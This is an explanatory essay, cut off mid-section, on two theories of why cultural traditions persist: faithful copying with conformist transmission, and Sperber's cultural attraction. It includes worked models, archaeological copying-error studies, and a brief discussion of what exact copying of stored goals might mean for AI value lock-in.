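# Faithful copying and cultural attraction: two theories of why traditions last, and what they imply for AI goals

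## Two explanations of why traditions stay the same

A tradition is a story, skill, belief or custom that lasts in a population longer than the people who carry it. Hardly anyone who tells *Cinderella* from memory repeats the version they heard word for word. Tellers drop a sister, lengthen the ball, or forget a line and make up another. Yet they keep including the wicked stepmother, the pumpkin coach and the marriage to the prince, and listeners who know the story still recognise it. The puzzle is why the changes don't usually add up over the generations to a different story.

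Researchers in cultural evolution, a field that applies ideas from evolutionary biology and psychology to the history of culture, have two explanations for why traditions last. Some argue that people copy what they learn fairly faithfully and choose whom to learn from in ways that stop errors from accumulating. Others emphasize *reconstruction*, in which learners build their own version of a tradition from partial evidence and prior knowledge. On this view, learners with similar minds and surroundings arrive at similar versions even if they copy badly.

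For most of its history the argument concerned stories, tools and religions, but it also bears on the goals of AI systems. Software, unlike a folktale, can pass from machine to machine unchanged, so these goals might outlast every human tradition. Whether they would last that long depends partly on how much of the persistence of traditions comes from copying.

### What passes between people

A *cultural variant* is one version of an idea, practice or artefact that people can acquire from one another. For example, *Cinderella* with a glass slipper and *Cinderella* with a golden one are two variants of a tale. A *mental representation* is an idea, belief or skill as one person's mind holds it. Other people cannot inspect it, so they infer it from *public representations*, which are speech, writing, behaviour or artefacts. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber made this distinction central to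 the subject. Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, describes culture as a mass of causal chains in which mental and public representations alternate. A grandmother's idea of the tale causes her to tell it, the telling causes an idea in the child, and decades later the child's idea causes another telling. A *transmission chain* is a series of people who each learned from the one before.

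*Copying fidelity* is how closely a learner's version matches the version they learned from, at a stated level of detail. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, use *Cinderella* to show why the level of detail matters. If the trait is the basic plot, in which a girl oppressed by her stepmother and stepsisters ends up marrying a prince, fidelity is high because nearly every teller preserves it. If the trait is the exact sentences, a teller who says "sad" where the last one said "unhappy" has already changed it. Fidelity also depends on whether the trait is a single story or a whole repertoire. A pupil who learns two of a teacher's three stories without altering either has copied both stories perfectly but the repertoire imperfectly. A general claim that people are good or bad copyists therefore means little unless we know what they are copying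 and at what level of detail.

### Stable lines and stable populations

A line of transmission is stable if its last version matches its first. A population is stable if the mix of variants in it stays the same from one generation to the next, regardless of who holds which variant. Either kind of stability can occur without the other.

Suppose a hundred singers know a song, fifty in version A and fifty in version B, and every pupil learns perfectly. Each singer of A teaches two pupils, each singer of B teaches one, and the teachers then retire. After three generations, 400 people sing A and 50 sing B. Both versions are unchanged, but A's share of the singers has risen from half to almost nine-tenths. This is *cultural selection*: change that occurs because people copy some variants, or the people who hold them, more than others. First names change in much the same way. They rise and fall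 in popularity, but parents mostly choose names already in use and seldom invent one, so Acerbi and Mesoudi use them as their standard case of faithful transmission.

Now suppose the hero of a tale performs three tasks. Three is easy to remember and sounds right, so a teller says "three" four times out of five, whatever number they heard, and otherwise says two or four. Only about one line of transmission in ten gets through ten retellings without a teller saying two or four. Yet the mix of versions in the population hardly changes, because about four in five tellers in every generation say "three". Three is a *cultural attractor*, a point in the space of possible variants on which changes made in transmission tend to converge.

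The example is deliberately extreme, in that the number a teller heard has no effect on the number they pass on. Real learners presumably take something from their source and supply the rest themselves. Still, the two cases show why it is hard to tell which explanation is right by looking at traditions from outside. If a village tells a tale much as it did a century ago, its people may be careful listeners, or they may just as easily be careless ones who all make the same repairs.

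### The copying school

The view that puts copying first goes back to the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson. Their *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) used mathematical methods from population biology, as Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman had done in a 1981 book, to work out what happens to a population whose members learn from one another by given rules. Following Darwin, they reasoned that selection changes a population whenever its members inherit traits and some traits are more likely than others to be passed on. This does not require genes. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in November 1986 illustrated the idea with what he called an implausible fantasy, in which academics imitate the professors who draw the largest audiences, so whatever draws large audiences spreads through the profession. Much of the school's later work concerns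 rules for choosing whom to copy. People may favour the successful, the prestigious or the majority, and each preference has different effects over many generations.

The same reviewer found the book persuasive but suspected a limit to the analogy. He wrote that evolutionary theory gets its power from assumptions that do not hold for culture: that mutations do not aim at improvement, that parents do not pass on what they acquired in life, and that inheritance comes in discrete units from two parents.

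Ten years later, Sperber and other anthropologists had developed similar doubts into a full objection, and Boyd replied with a younger colleague, Joseph Henrich. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) thought it plausible that, for a wide range of culture, learning is inaccurate and learners' minds distort what they receive. But they rejected the inference that copying from chosen people therefore cannot keep a tradition stable. If learners consult several people and adopt the most common variant among them, a rule called *conformist transmission*, a tradition can stay stable in the population even while individuals constantly misunderstand one another. On this account, the critics had overlooked this population-level effect because they looked at single acts of learning.

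The school also denies that its theory ever needed exact copies. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, point out that about half of the 38 models in the 1985 book deal with traits that vary continuously, and treat the accuracy of transmission as an adjustable parameter. They give the example of a young hunter who averages the arrow lengths of the three most successful hunters he knows. His arrow need not match any of theirs, but he has still inherited its length from hunters he chose for their success.

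### The reconstruction school

Sperber set out the rival view in *Explaining Culture* (1996), a collection of essays. He was arguing against Richard Dawkins as well as Boyd and Richerson. Dawkins had proposed "memes", units of culture that replicate themselves with occasional variations, on which selection then acts. In Sperber's view, imitation and communication transform what they transmit, and an exact copy is the limiting case of zero transformation. The transformations are not random. Near an attractor they tend to be small and to cancel one another out, so from a distance the result looks like replication.

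Whatever causes the convergence is called a *factor of attraction*, and it need not lie in the mind. *Cultural Attractors*, an encyclopedia article by Claidière and Sperber (2024), gives the example of dry stone walling, the craft of building walls without mortar, which exists all over the world. Every stone has its own shape, so an apprentice cannot learn the craft just by copying where a master puts each one. Gravity and the properties of the available stone push builders towards the same solutions. Sperber has been clear that calling something an attractor does not explain it, and that someone still has to find the causes.

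Cultural attraction theorists argue that a tradition can stay the same even when people are not reliable copiers. The anthropologist Olivier Morin illustrates this in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (2016) with a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If someone keeps feeding the copies back in, the sheet eventually comes out black, and every copy after that is perfect. A visitor who arrived at that point would conclude that the machine worked. In the same way, people may pass on a legend almost unchanged because it already has the shape that human memory would give it, which does not show that they would copy other legends as well. Morin concludes that faithful copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tradition to last, though he agrees that it happens.

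### What the schools still dispute

Claidière and Sperber write that researchers commonly accept, in principle, that both copying and attraction shape cultural evolution, but disagree about how much each contributes and how they fit together. The difference between the two can be subtle, as memory for folktales shows. Some versions of a tale are easier to remember than others. A teller who has heard several versions may pick a memorable one and repeat it, which is selection. Or the teller's memory may reshape whatever they heard until it is memorable, which is attraction. Both may well happen in the same teller.

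Acerbi and Mesoudi see little real disagreement between the two theories. They place faithful and transforming transmission at the ends of a continuum, with first names near one end and oral stories near the other, and think evidence should decide where each kind of culture falls. They add that Boyd and Richerson had modelled transformation from the start as *guided variation*, in which individuals alter what they have learned in a common direction before others learn it from them. Morin objects that guided variation treats learning from others and learning by oneself as separate processes. He thinks the same mental processes preserve one legend and distort another, depending on how well the legend suits them. Claidière and Sperber suggest treating faithful copying as a special case of attraction, in which changes are too rare to disrupt the tradition. The two sides' formal models also differ.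 Henrich and Boyd found that when selection and attraction both act, selection alone determines the final outcome. Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* that both affect the outcome when attraction is probabilistic.

The disagreement matters in practice because the two mechanisms fail under different conditions. A tradition maintained by copying is in danger when teachers become scarce or learners become careless. One maintained by attraction can survive careless learners, but it will change if the factor that keeps it stable changes, for instance if builders move to a region with a different kind of stone.

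### Exact copies and AI goals

People cannot copy a mental representation directly. They have to guess at it from public representations, and both schools build their theories around that guess. Computers can copy without guessing. A *stored goal* is the recorded form of what an AI system is meant to pursue, which can be a text, the system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds), or a whole preserved system. An engineer can copy a stored goal without understanding it, and the copy can match the original in every bit.

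Acerbi and Mesoudi note that people already copy some ordinary culture with practically no change, as when they share a post on a social network. They also cite a study by Lada Adamic and colleagues of posts that readers had to copy and paste. The mutation rate was 11 per cent, and some of the changes tended in a particular direction. For example, conservatives changed a sentence saying that no one should die because they lack affordable health insurance into one opposing government involvement in health care.

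If imperfect copying is the weak point of human traditions, then AI could remove it. Much of the concern about *lock-in* comes from this possibility. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of a civilisation, such as its governing values, stays fixed for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that advanced AI could make lock-in feasible. But locking in a civilisation's governing values would take more than storing them in a durable file. Whoever governs would also have to keep acting on them, and their actions could change a good deal even if the file stayed the same.

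A tradition can stay the same in its stored wording or code, in the meaning that a reader or a system takes from it, or in the conduct that follows, and one of these can stay the same while another changes. A printed recipe for lasagne keeps its wording for decades, while cooks differ over what "simmer" means and serve different dishes. Acerbi and Mesoudi repeat Richerson and Boyd's point that people who tie the same bowline may each have a very different mental representation of it. *Cinderella* keeps roughly the same meaning through many changes of wording.

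Suppose an AI system is instructed to protect the health of the people it serves, and those instructions are copied without error for a thousand years. The people will change, along with their illnesses and their ideas of what health is. The system will have to apply the same words to these new conditions, and copying the words perfectly doesn't determine how it should. Copying the weights as well preserves more, since they also shape how the system interprets its instructions. But identical weights guarantee the same interpretation only when the input is the same, and after a thousand years the input will include things that nobody had encountered at the start.

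## Stability from copying

Organisms copy their genes almost perfectly, which is much of the reason populations change so slowly. People learn from one another far less accurately. Henrich and Boyd model a tradition that people pass on the way organisms pass on genes, but with human error rates. The tradition disappears within a few generations, but it survives when they change one assumption.

### What errors do to a tradition

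Take a large population in which everyone holds one of two cultural variants, A or B, and let q be the share who hold A. Each member of the next generation learns from one random person and comes away with the wrong variant with probability u. A learner can end up with A in two ways, by learning correctly from someone who holds A or by learning wrongly from someone who holds B. The first has probability q(1 − u) and the second (1 − q)u. Adding them gives the share of A in the next generation:

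q′ = (1 − 2u)q + u

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q′ − ½ = (1 − 2u)(q − ½), so each generation multiplies the population's distance from an even split by 1 − 2u. Errors move the population towards an even split because more learners try to copy the more common variant, and therefore more of them get it wrong. If 80 per cent hold A and u is 0.2, then 16 per cent of all learners mistake A for B, while only 4 per cent mistake B for A, so A's share falls to 68 per cent.

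For genes, u is about one in a million. At that rate, the distance from one half takes about 347,000 generations to halve, or more than eight million years in humans. Mutation is so weak that even very slight natural selection can overcome it.

With u = 0.2, the same equation gives a very different result. A learner who guesses blindly between two variants is right half the time, so an error rate of 0.2 is equivalent to learning correctly 60 per cent of the time and guessing the other 40 per cent. The distance from one half is now multiplied by 0.6 each generation, and a population that starts with 80 per cent A has about 52 per cent after five generations. Any two villages would soon have the same even mixture, whatever their ancestors did. Sperber and other critics argued that inaccurate learning has this consequence, and Henrich and Boyd agree when each learner relies on a single person.

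### Following the majority

A gene is copied from a single parental gene, but a child can learn a tradition from many people, so Henrich and Boyd's second model lets each learner consult several.

1. The learner observes n random members of the previous generation.
2. The learner infers from each person's behaviour which variant that person holds, and gets it wrong with probability u. Any one person therefore seems to hold A with probability p = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u, which is the old equation again.
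3. The learner adopts whichever variant seems to be the more common.

The new share of A is the probability that more than half of the n readings come out as A:

q′ = Σ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2

Suppose that everyone holds A, that each learner observes ten people, and that u, the chance of misreading any one of them, is still 0.2. On average the learner reads eight people correctly and two wrongly. To adopt B, the learner has to misread at least half of the ten. The chance of misreading six or more is about 0.6 per cent, and the chance of misreading exactly five is about 2.6 per cent. If learners settle ties at random, about 2 per cent of them adopt B, which is the figure Henrich and Boyd report and a tenth of the rate at which they misread individuals. (The printed sum includes only strict majorities for A, so taken literally it counts every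 tie as B and gives an error of about 3.3 per cent.)

The table shows the percentage of the population holding A under each rule, with u = 0.2 and ties split evenly.

| Generation | Each learner copies one person | Each learner follows the apparent majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 68 | 87 |
| 2 | 61 | 93 |
| 3 | 56 | 96 |
| 4 | 54 | 97 |
| 5 | 52 | 97 |

Conformist transmission protects a tradition roughly as error correction protects a computer file, where redundancy lets a machine repair random faults.

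Under the majority rule the population has two stable equilibria, one with about 97 per cent holding A and one with about 3 per cent. At each of them, learners' errors exactly balance the pull of the majority. An even split is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, since a small lead for either variant grows by nearly half in the next generation, and whichever variant is ahead at the start takes over. Suppose two neighbouring villages have the same minds, environment and error rate, but one begins with 80 per cent A and the other with 20 per cent. They end up at 97 and 3 per cent and stay there. In an earlier paper, Henrich and Boyd (1998) use conformism in this way to explain how groups stay culturally distinct. Their analysis also suggests that evolution would favour conformist learning under a very broad range of conditions.

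Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's explanation of why traditions last requires accurate replication only at the level of the population. People who summarise the debate often say that it relies on accurate copying between individuals.

The model also depends on a few other conditions, one of which is that learners observe enough people. At u = 0.2, following the majority of three does not stop the slide towards an even split. Following the majority of five does, but the common variant settles at about 85 per cent instead of 97. At u = 0.3, learners need to observe about twenty people to bring the error in a uniform population down to 3 per cent. A child easily sees twenty people greet one another or hold a spoon, but an apprentice in a village with one blacksmith has only one person to copy.

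The errors also have to be independent and equally likely for both variants. Suppose everyone in a village holds A, but something about A makes learners mistake it for B six times out of ten. A learner who consults one person then has a 40 per cent chance of acquiring A. A learner who follows the majority of ten has only about a 27 per cent chance, because the extra observations repeat the same mistake. Following the majority reduces random error but amplifies a strong shared bias. The second model therefore answers the argument from inaccuracy, but not Sperber's main claim, which was that human errors share a direction.

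Conformity also has a drawback, since it filters out improvements along with errors. Henrich and Boyd show that a better variant can still spread if its holders are twice as successful and learners prefer to observe successful people. A smaller advantage may not be enough. With samples of ten and u = 0.2, a variant that starts at the usual 3 per cent and makes its holders one and a half times as successful would stall below 4 per cent. Henrich and Boyd accept that only selection about as strong as the pull of the majority will produce adaptation. They don't think this is a serious problem, because cultural selection is probably much stronger than natural selection, and they point out that innovations spread over decades.

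### Do people learn this way?

It is easy to show that majorities influence people, but much harder to show that people are conformist learners in the sense the model requires. *Model 5*, a tutorial on simulating conformist bias, explains the difference with a trait that 70 per cent of a population holds. A learner who copies a random person has a 70 per cent chance of adopting the trait, and a conformist learner has a higher chance. For example, a learner who observed ten random people without error and copied the majority would adopt it about 90 per cent of the time. A graph of the probability of adopting the trait against how common it is shows a straight line for random copying and an S-shaped curve for conformist learning.

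Many of the classic experiments can't distinguish between these. Henrich and Boyd cite a meta-analysis of studies based on Solomon Asch's line-judgement task, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing a group give a plainly wrong answer. Many go along with the group. But in the basic version the group is unanimous, so a person who copied one random member would also give the wrong answer. To find an S-shaped curve, experimenters have to vary the size of the majority and measure how often people follow it. Henrich and Boyd also cite laboratory work on economic decisions, strategy games and food choices, and Henrich's analysis of how innovations spread outside the laboratory.

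Even when researchers find an S-shaped curve, they disagree about what it means. Some modellers argue that learners with no preference for the majority can also produce one, for instance if they like one variant better or are reluctant to give up what they already do. Others reply that these alternatives rest on unrealistic assumptions or apply only in special cases, and that experiments have already given robust evidence of conformist transmission in humans and other animals. The second group seems to have the better case for using the S-curve as a test in general, but each experiment still has to rule out the alternatives.

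The model also suggests that conformity could be hard to detect in experiments. Conformists who misread people one time in five follow a much flatter curve than conformists who never do. When 70 per cent of a population holds a trait, they adopt it about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for random copyists who make no errors. An experimenter who found 77 per cent might conclude that people hardly conform at all. Yet a difference of that size is enough to keep two villages' traditions different, because it recurs every generation.

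### Skills that nobody copies exactly

The first two variants were simple alternatives, but many traditions are skills that people can do better or worse. For these, Henrich and Boyd offer a third model, in which no learner ever makes an exact copy.

Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The learner's own skill is then a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Two numbers describe the draw. The first, α, is how far the most likely result falls short of the teacher's skill. The second, β, is how widely results scatter. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. If z is skill, the average changes each generation by

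Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and 0.577 is a rounded mathematical constant. The first term is the loss from learning badly. The second is the gain from having many people try, because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten and the next generation learns from the best. The average skill rises if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If the typical loss is five times the scatter, the skill improves only with more than about 83 learners, and with fewer it decays. If the loss is seven times the scatter, the threshold is about 616. Less accurate learning doesn't always raise the threshold. Henrich and Boyd point out that adaptation survives if the typical loss doubles while the scatter triples. The ratio then falls from 5 to about 3.3, and about 16 learners are enough.

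The scatter helps because it supplies the variation that learners select from. When β is zero and α is not, everyone makes the same mistake, and the skill declines by α in every generation, however large the population is. Henrich and Boyd suggest that some religious beliefs have a large α and a small β, and so should not be expected to improve cumulatively. When both α and β are zero, every learner copies the best existing technique perfectly, including any flaws, so Δz is zero and the skill neither improves nor declines.

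The model assumes that every learner finds and copies the single best person. Real learners also tend to copy skilled people, but less perfectly. According to the research that Chudek and colleagues review, children learning the names of objects or how to use artefacts prefer to imitate more skilful people, even if that means choosing a stranger over a teacher from their preschool. They still do so a week after seeing the person's skill. But nobody in a large population knows who all the best hunters are. If learners copy someone who is merely good, the second term shrinks and it takes more people to keep the skill going.

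Henrich used this model to explain why people in Tasmania lost technologies over the last 8,000 years, arguing that a sudden drop in population set off the decline. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this kind of explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. The equation can be mathematically correct even if population size rarely decided whether a prehistoric technology survived, since the threshold also depends on α and β, which archaeologists can't observe directly.

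### Fidelity and the growth of culture

Henrich and Boyd showed that culture can adapt without accurate copying, but others who put copying first still give fidelity a large role. Chudek and colleagues deny that cultural evolution needs exact copies, but they argue that our ancestors developed *cumulative culture*, in which people build up techniques that no individual could invent alone, partly because they learned from one another so faithfully. These claims are compatible, since a species may be able to adapt with poor copying and still build up much more if it copies well.

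Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, tried to test how much fidelity matters by using a simulation. Their simulated group starts with two of the ten simple traits it could invent. At each step, the group invents a new trait from scratch, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. The simulation runs for 5,000 steps, and less useful traits tend to disappear first. Lewis and Laland repeated it with different probabilities for the four events, then combined measures such as the number, complexity and usefulness of traits into one score for how cumulative the culture had become.

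The rate of trait loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in that score, and the rate of combining traits explained 30 per cent. These percentages come from separate analyses, so they don't have to add up to 100. The rate of inventing new traits had no significant effect. Cumulative culture appeared only when losses made up half or less of all events, and there was a large jump between loss rates of 0.5 and 0.4.

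This is weaker evidence for fidelity than the paper's title suggests. Lewis and Laland never simulate one individual copying another. They use the rate at which the whole group loses traits as a proxy for copying fidelity, because earlier work found that traits last exponentially longer as transmission becomes more accurate. That link is plausible, but the majority rule shows that a population can also keep a trait while its members copy badly, so a low loss rate does not require accurate copying by individuals. The threshold at one half also depends heavily on the set-up. Every event in the main simulation is either a gain or a loss, so once losses exceed half of all events, the group loses traits faster than it makes them. To address the related concern that less loss just meant more creativity, Lewis and Laland let all four rates vary independently, and loss remained the most important.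 They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured the fidelity of different kinds of social learning, such as teaching and imitation, or typical rates in different species.

Retaining traits also had a drawback in the simulation. When the group modified traits often and rarely lost any, it accumulated many variants of low usefulness, and no best way of doing anything took over. Lewis and Laland attribute this to the lack of loss. This failure differs from the frozen skill in the third model, where there was no variation to improve on.

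### Measuring the errors

Archaeologists have come closest to measuring copying error, by looking at the size of artefacts. Jelmer Eerkens and Carl Lipo started from the fact that people usually see two lines as the same length if they differ by less than about 3 per cent. A potter who copies a bowl by eye can therefore be about 3 per cent out without noticing, and the next potter copies that error and adds another.

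Eerkens and Lipo simulated ten separate transmission chains with random copying errors of 3 per cent. The average size across the chains stayed the same, but the chains drifted apart. The expected spread between chains, as a fraction of the starting size, is √((1 + σ²)ᵗ − 1), where σ is the size of a typical error and t is the number of copies. With 3 per cent errors, the spread is about 10 per cent after ten copies and 31 per cent after a hundred. They compared this pattern with real artefacts. The thickness of projectile points from Owens Valley in California varied more and more, as the model predicted. The width of the points' bases, and the diameter and thickness of Late Woodland pots from North America, varied less than predicted. Some process, perhaps conformist transmission, had apparently limited the variation in those dimensions.

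Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, checked the 3 per cent figure with 200 people in 20 chains of ten. Each participant saw the previous participant's picture of a stone handaxe on an iPad and resized a second picture to match it, with no time limit. The first handaxe in every chain was 10 centimetres tall. The adjustable picture started out larger than the target in half the chains and smaller in the other half.

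The typical copying error was 3.4 per cent, close to what Eerkens and Lipo had assumed, and the chains drifted apart about as fast as the model predicted. But when the adjustable picture started out too large, participants tended to leave it slightly too large, and over ten generations the handaxes grew more than chance would explain. When it started out too small, the handaxes shrank, though not by a statistically significant amount. The way people did the copying therefore seems to have biased their errors in one direction, even in this simple task. Kempe and colleagues caution that the effect may be peculiar to the iPad. If it is more general, artefacts made by removing material, such as stone tools, might slowly grow over the generations, while those made by adding material, such as woven baskets, might shrink.

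The experiment measured only how well people can match a size by eye, and making the object is much harder. Chudek and colleagues report that healthy, well-educated adults with a finished stone tool in front of them and no time limit cannot make one as well as experts did in the Acheulean, the stone-working tradition that produced the handaxes. The 3.4 per cent is therefore best taken as the minimum error for unaided copying of size. It is not an estimate for crafts in general, let alone for stories or beliefs.

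Kempe and colleagues then compared the model with measurements of 2,601 handaxes made between 1.5 million and 300,000 years ago, from 21 sites in Africa, the Middle East and Britain. The standard deviation of their length was 30 per cent of the average. If the toolmakers had made errors as large as the participants', drift alone would have produced more variation than that in fewer than 200 generations, or about 4,000 years. The handaxes span roughly 60,000 generations, and for drift to produce only the observed variation over that time, the typical error would have had to be about 0.17 per cent, one-twentieth of the error in the experiment. The toolmakers can't have been that accurate, so something other than careful copying must have limited the range of sizes.

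This conclusion calls for caution because Kempe and colleagues assume that every line of toolmakers was independent, when real lines branch and die out. *Reconciling and Reassessing the Accumulated Copying Error Model's Population‐Level Predictions* (2020) adds that the model's standard predictions hold only if the population contains infinitely many separate chains and the trait can take any positive value. Still, a twentyfold gap is large, and Kempe and colleagues doubt that handaxe size as a whole simply drifted.

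They suggest three explanations. One is cultural selection, if handaxes that didn't fit the hand fell out of use and fewer people copied them. Another is drift, which may have kept variation stable, as some earlier models allow. The third is that toolmakers never learned a precise size from anyone, and may instead have found a good size by using handaxes themselves. In that case, sizes stayed similar for more than a million years because hands and butchery stayed similar, and each generation could have worked out the right size even if it had copied the last one badly.

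## Stability from reconstruction

Each generation of toolmakers may have worked out a good handaxe size independently. Sperber thinks much of culture lasts for this kind of reason, including stories and beliefs, which people can't test by handling them as they can a handaxe.

### Evidence instead of copies

Listeners can't inspect a speaker's mental representation, so in Sperber's account they build an idea from what they already know, using the speaker's words and gestures as evidence.

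*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) illustrates this with a child learning the word "dog". She can hear and imitate the sound, but she can't hear the meaning. An adult says "what a nice dog!" while they both look at a terrier, and the child has to work out that the word also applies to poodles but not to cats. If she succeeds, she and the adult use the word the same way, although she never had access to the adult's concept.

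Most learning combines copying and reconstruction. A student who takes notes in a lecture copies much of what the lecturer writes, but if the lecturer misspells a word, the student will probably write it correctly. If students only copied, the misspelling would pass into their notes and on to anyone who learned from those notes. How closely people try to copy depends on what they want. A child who wants to tie her own shoes does best to copy someone else's movements exactly, while an experienced cook changes a new recipe to suit his taste the first time he makes it.

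Following the majority helps keep whichever variant is already common in place. Reconstruction can also keep a tradition stable if learners make similar changes, but it favours the variants those changes lead to.

### Factors of attraction

Claidière and Sperber classify factors of attraction by whether they lie in people's minds or in their surroundings, whether they are general or local, and whether nature or culture produced them.

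Colour words show how different kinds of factors can support the same sort of tradition. A child learning "red" hears people apply it to many shades. Her colour vision makes some reds stand out, and she comes to treat those as the best examples, even if nobody showed her exactly those shades. She doesn't adopt the first shade as the standard or average them all. Other people's vision works in much the same way, so speakers agree on the most typical red, even across many languages. Colour vision has less influence on what people mean by words such as "crimson" and "indigo", and their ideas of these colours vary more. But where people often see indigo-dyed cloth, the cloth gives them a common standard for "indigo".

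Claidière and Sperber also cite evidence that ultraviolet light levels and the presence of large bodies of water may influence whether a language settles on a separate word for blue or uses one word for both blue and green.

Dry stone walling depends partly on gravity, which is the same everywhere, and partly on the local stone. Builders who have granite use somewhat different techniques from those who have limestone.

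| Factor | What it helps to stabilise | Mind or environment | General or local | Natural or cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human colour vision | The meaning of "red" | Mind | General | Natural |
| Colour words that people already know | Which new colour words catch on | Mind | Local | Cultural |
| Indigo-dyed cloth | The meaning of "indigo" | Environment | Local | Cultural |
| Gravity | Ways of building a dry stone wall | Environment | General | Natural |
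| Granite or limestone | Regional styles of wall | Environment | Local | Natural |

Some factors fall between these categories. Measuring tools, for example, are objects in the environment that also extend what a mind can do, and reading is a cultural skill built on evolved abilities. Traditions can also support each other. Shamanism gives people a favourable way to interpret hallucinations, and the hallucinations seem to confirm the shaman's powers, so each makes the other more likely to last.

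The classification matters for predicting how long a tradition will last. Morin expects traditions that appeal for local reasons to be short-lived as a rule, and many long-lasting ones to depend on widespread preferences. Research has looked mostly at evolved features of the mind and much less at the environment.

### A matrix of changes

Claidière and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate where a culture will go when its members keep changing what they learn. They start with a list of types, such as the versions of a tale. For every pair of types X and Y, they write down a number I(X,Y), the average number of items of type Y that one item of type X will produce at the next step. If N(X) is the number of items of type X now, the number of items of type Y at the next step is

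N′(Y) = Σ N(X) · I(X,Y), summed over every type X

Dividing by the total gives Y's share of the population. The square table of all the numbers I(X,Y) is an *evolutionary causal matrix*.

They illustrate it with invented numbers for the Latin word "data", which English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if nearly everyone starts by saying "dar-ta", after 40 steps 86 per cent of uses are "day-ta". The two pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so the difference comes entirely from people who hear one and say the other.

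The types can also differ in kind. In a second example, one type is a person's memory of a folktale and the other is a telling of it. Each memory leads to six hearings. People need to hear the tale about five times before they remember it properly, so each hearing produces on average a fifth of a memory. Each memory therefore leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new ones, and the tale spreads. If people needed seven hearings, each memory would lead to fewer than one new memory, and the tale would die out.

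The mathematics is simplest when each person teaches exactly one learner. The numbers in each row then add up to one, and each number is the probability that a learner ends up with a given version. If the rows had different totals, some versions would have more descendants than others. That would introduce selection, and researchers dispute how selection and attraction combine. Suppose a tale has three versions, A, B and C, and tellers pass them on as follows.

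| Version the learner hears | Learner ends up with A | Learner ends up with B | Learner ends up with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Only A is likely to survive a single retelling. Someone who hears B usually ends up with A, and someone who hears C usually ends up with B or A. If a, b and c are the shares of the three versions, their shares in the next generation are

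a′ = 0.9a + 0.6b + 0.2c
b′ = 0.1a + 0.3b + 0.5c
c′ = 0.1b + 0.3c

The population stops changing when each new share equals the old one. The third equation then gives 0.7c = 0.1b, so b is 7 times c. The first gives 0.1a = 0.6b + 0.2c, so a is 44 times c. The shares add up to one, so A has 44/52 of the population, B has 7/52 and C has 1/52, or about 85, 13 and 2 per cent.

The population reaches these shares from any starting point. The table shows the percentage that holds A when everyone starts with A and when everyone starts with C.

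| Generation | Everyone starts with A | Everyone starts with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 20 |
| 2 | 87 | 54 |
| 3 | 86 | 71 |
| 5 | 85 | 82 |
| 10 | 85 | 85 |

Once the population has settled, 19 per cent of learners still end up with a different version from the one they heard, but in each generation as many move to A as move away from it.

Henrich and Boyd's first model ended in an even split because errors were equally likely in both directions. Here most errors lead to A, so the same kind of learning keeps A common.

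### How much of the starting point survives

This kind of stability has the drawback of hiding how a tradition began. If one village starts with version A of the tale and another with version C, their shares of A differ by three percentage points after five generations and by less than a tenth of a point after ten. A visitor would then find the same mixture in both and couldn't tell which village had started with which version. The similarity also wouldn't show that the villages had ever been in contact.

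The past leaves more of a trace if there are several attractors and learners seldom move from near one to near another. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out the simplest case, a chain of learners who each acquire one of two languages. Let x be the probability that a learner who hears the first language acquires the second, and y the probability of the reverse. In the long run, the probability that a learner speaks the first language is y/(x + y). In each generation, the difference between the current probability and this long-run value is multiplied by 1 − x − y.

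The same equations apply to a tale that has two clusters of versions. Suppose the hero performs three tasks in one cluster and seven in the other. Tellers often slip to a neighbouring number, such as four or six, and later tellers correct it. But only one learner in a hundred switches to the other cluster. Two villages that start in different clusters then take about 34 generations, or roughly 850 years at 25 years a generation, to lose half the difference between them. If one learner in a thousand switches, it takes about 346 generations. If nobody switches, the difference is permanent, even if tellers are careless about everything else.

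The long-run shares depend on the ratio of x to y, but the speed of reaching them depends on their sum. If 1 per cent of learners move from three to seven and 3 per cent move from seven to three, three eventually gets 75 per cent. With 0.1 and 0.3 per cent it still gets 75 per cent, but the change takes about ten times as long. A tradition can therefore look stable for centuries while it is still slowly changing.

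Words illustrate the difference between one attractor and many. People everywhere have similar minds and encounter similar dogs, so they reconstruct much the same meaning for "dog". French and English both having a word with that meaning is therefore little evidence of how the languages are related. A word's sound could have been almost anything, so similar sounds for the same meaning are much better evidence of a shared past.

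### Learners with a shared prior

The matrix does not explain why learners make the changes they do. Griffiths and Kalish answer this for learners who follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating beliefs on evidence. Their learners form a chain in which each person hears some sentences from the person before, infers which language that person speaks, and produces new sentences for the next person.

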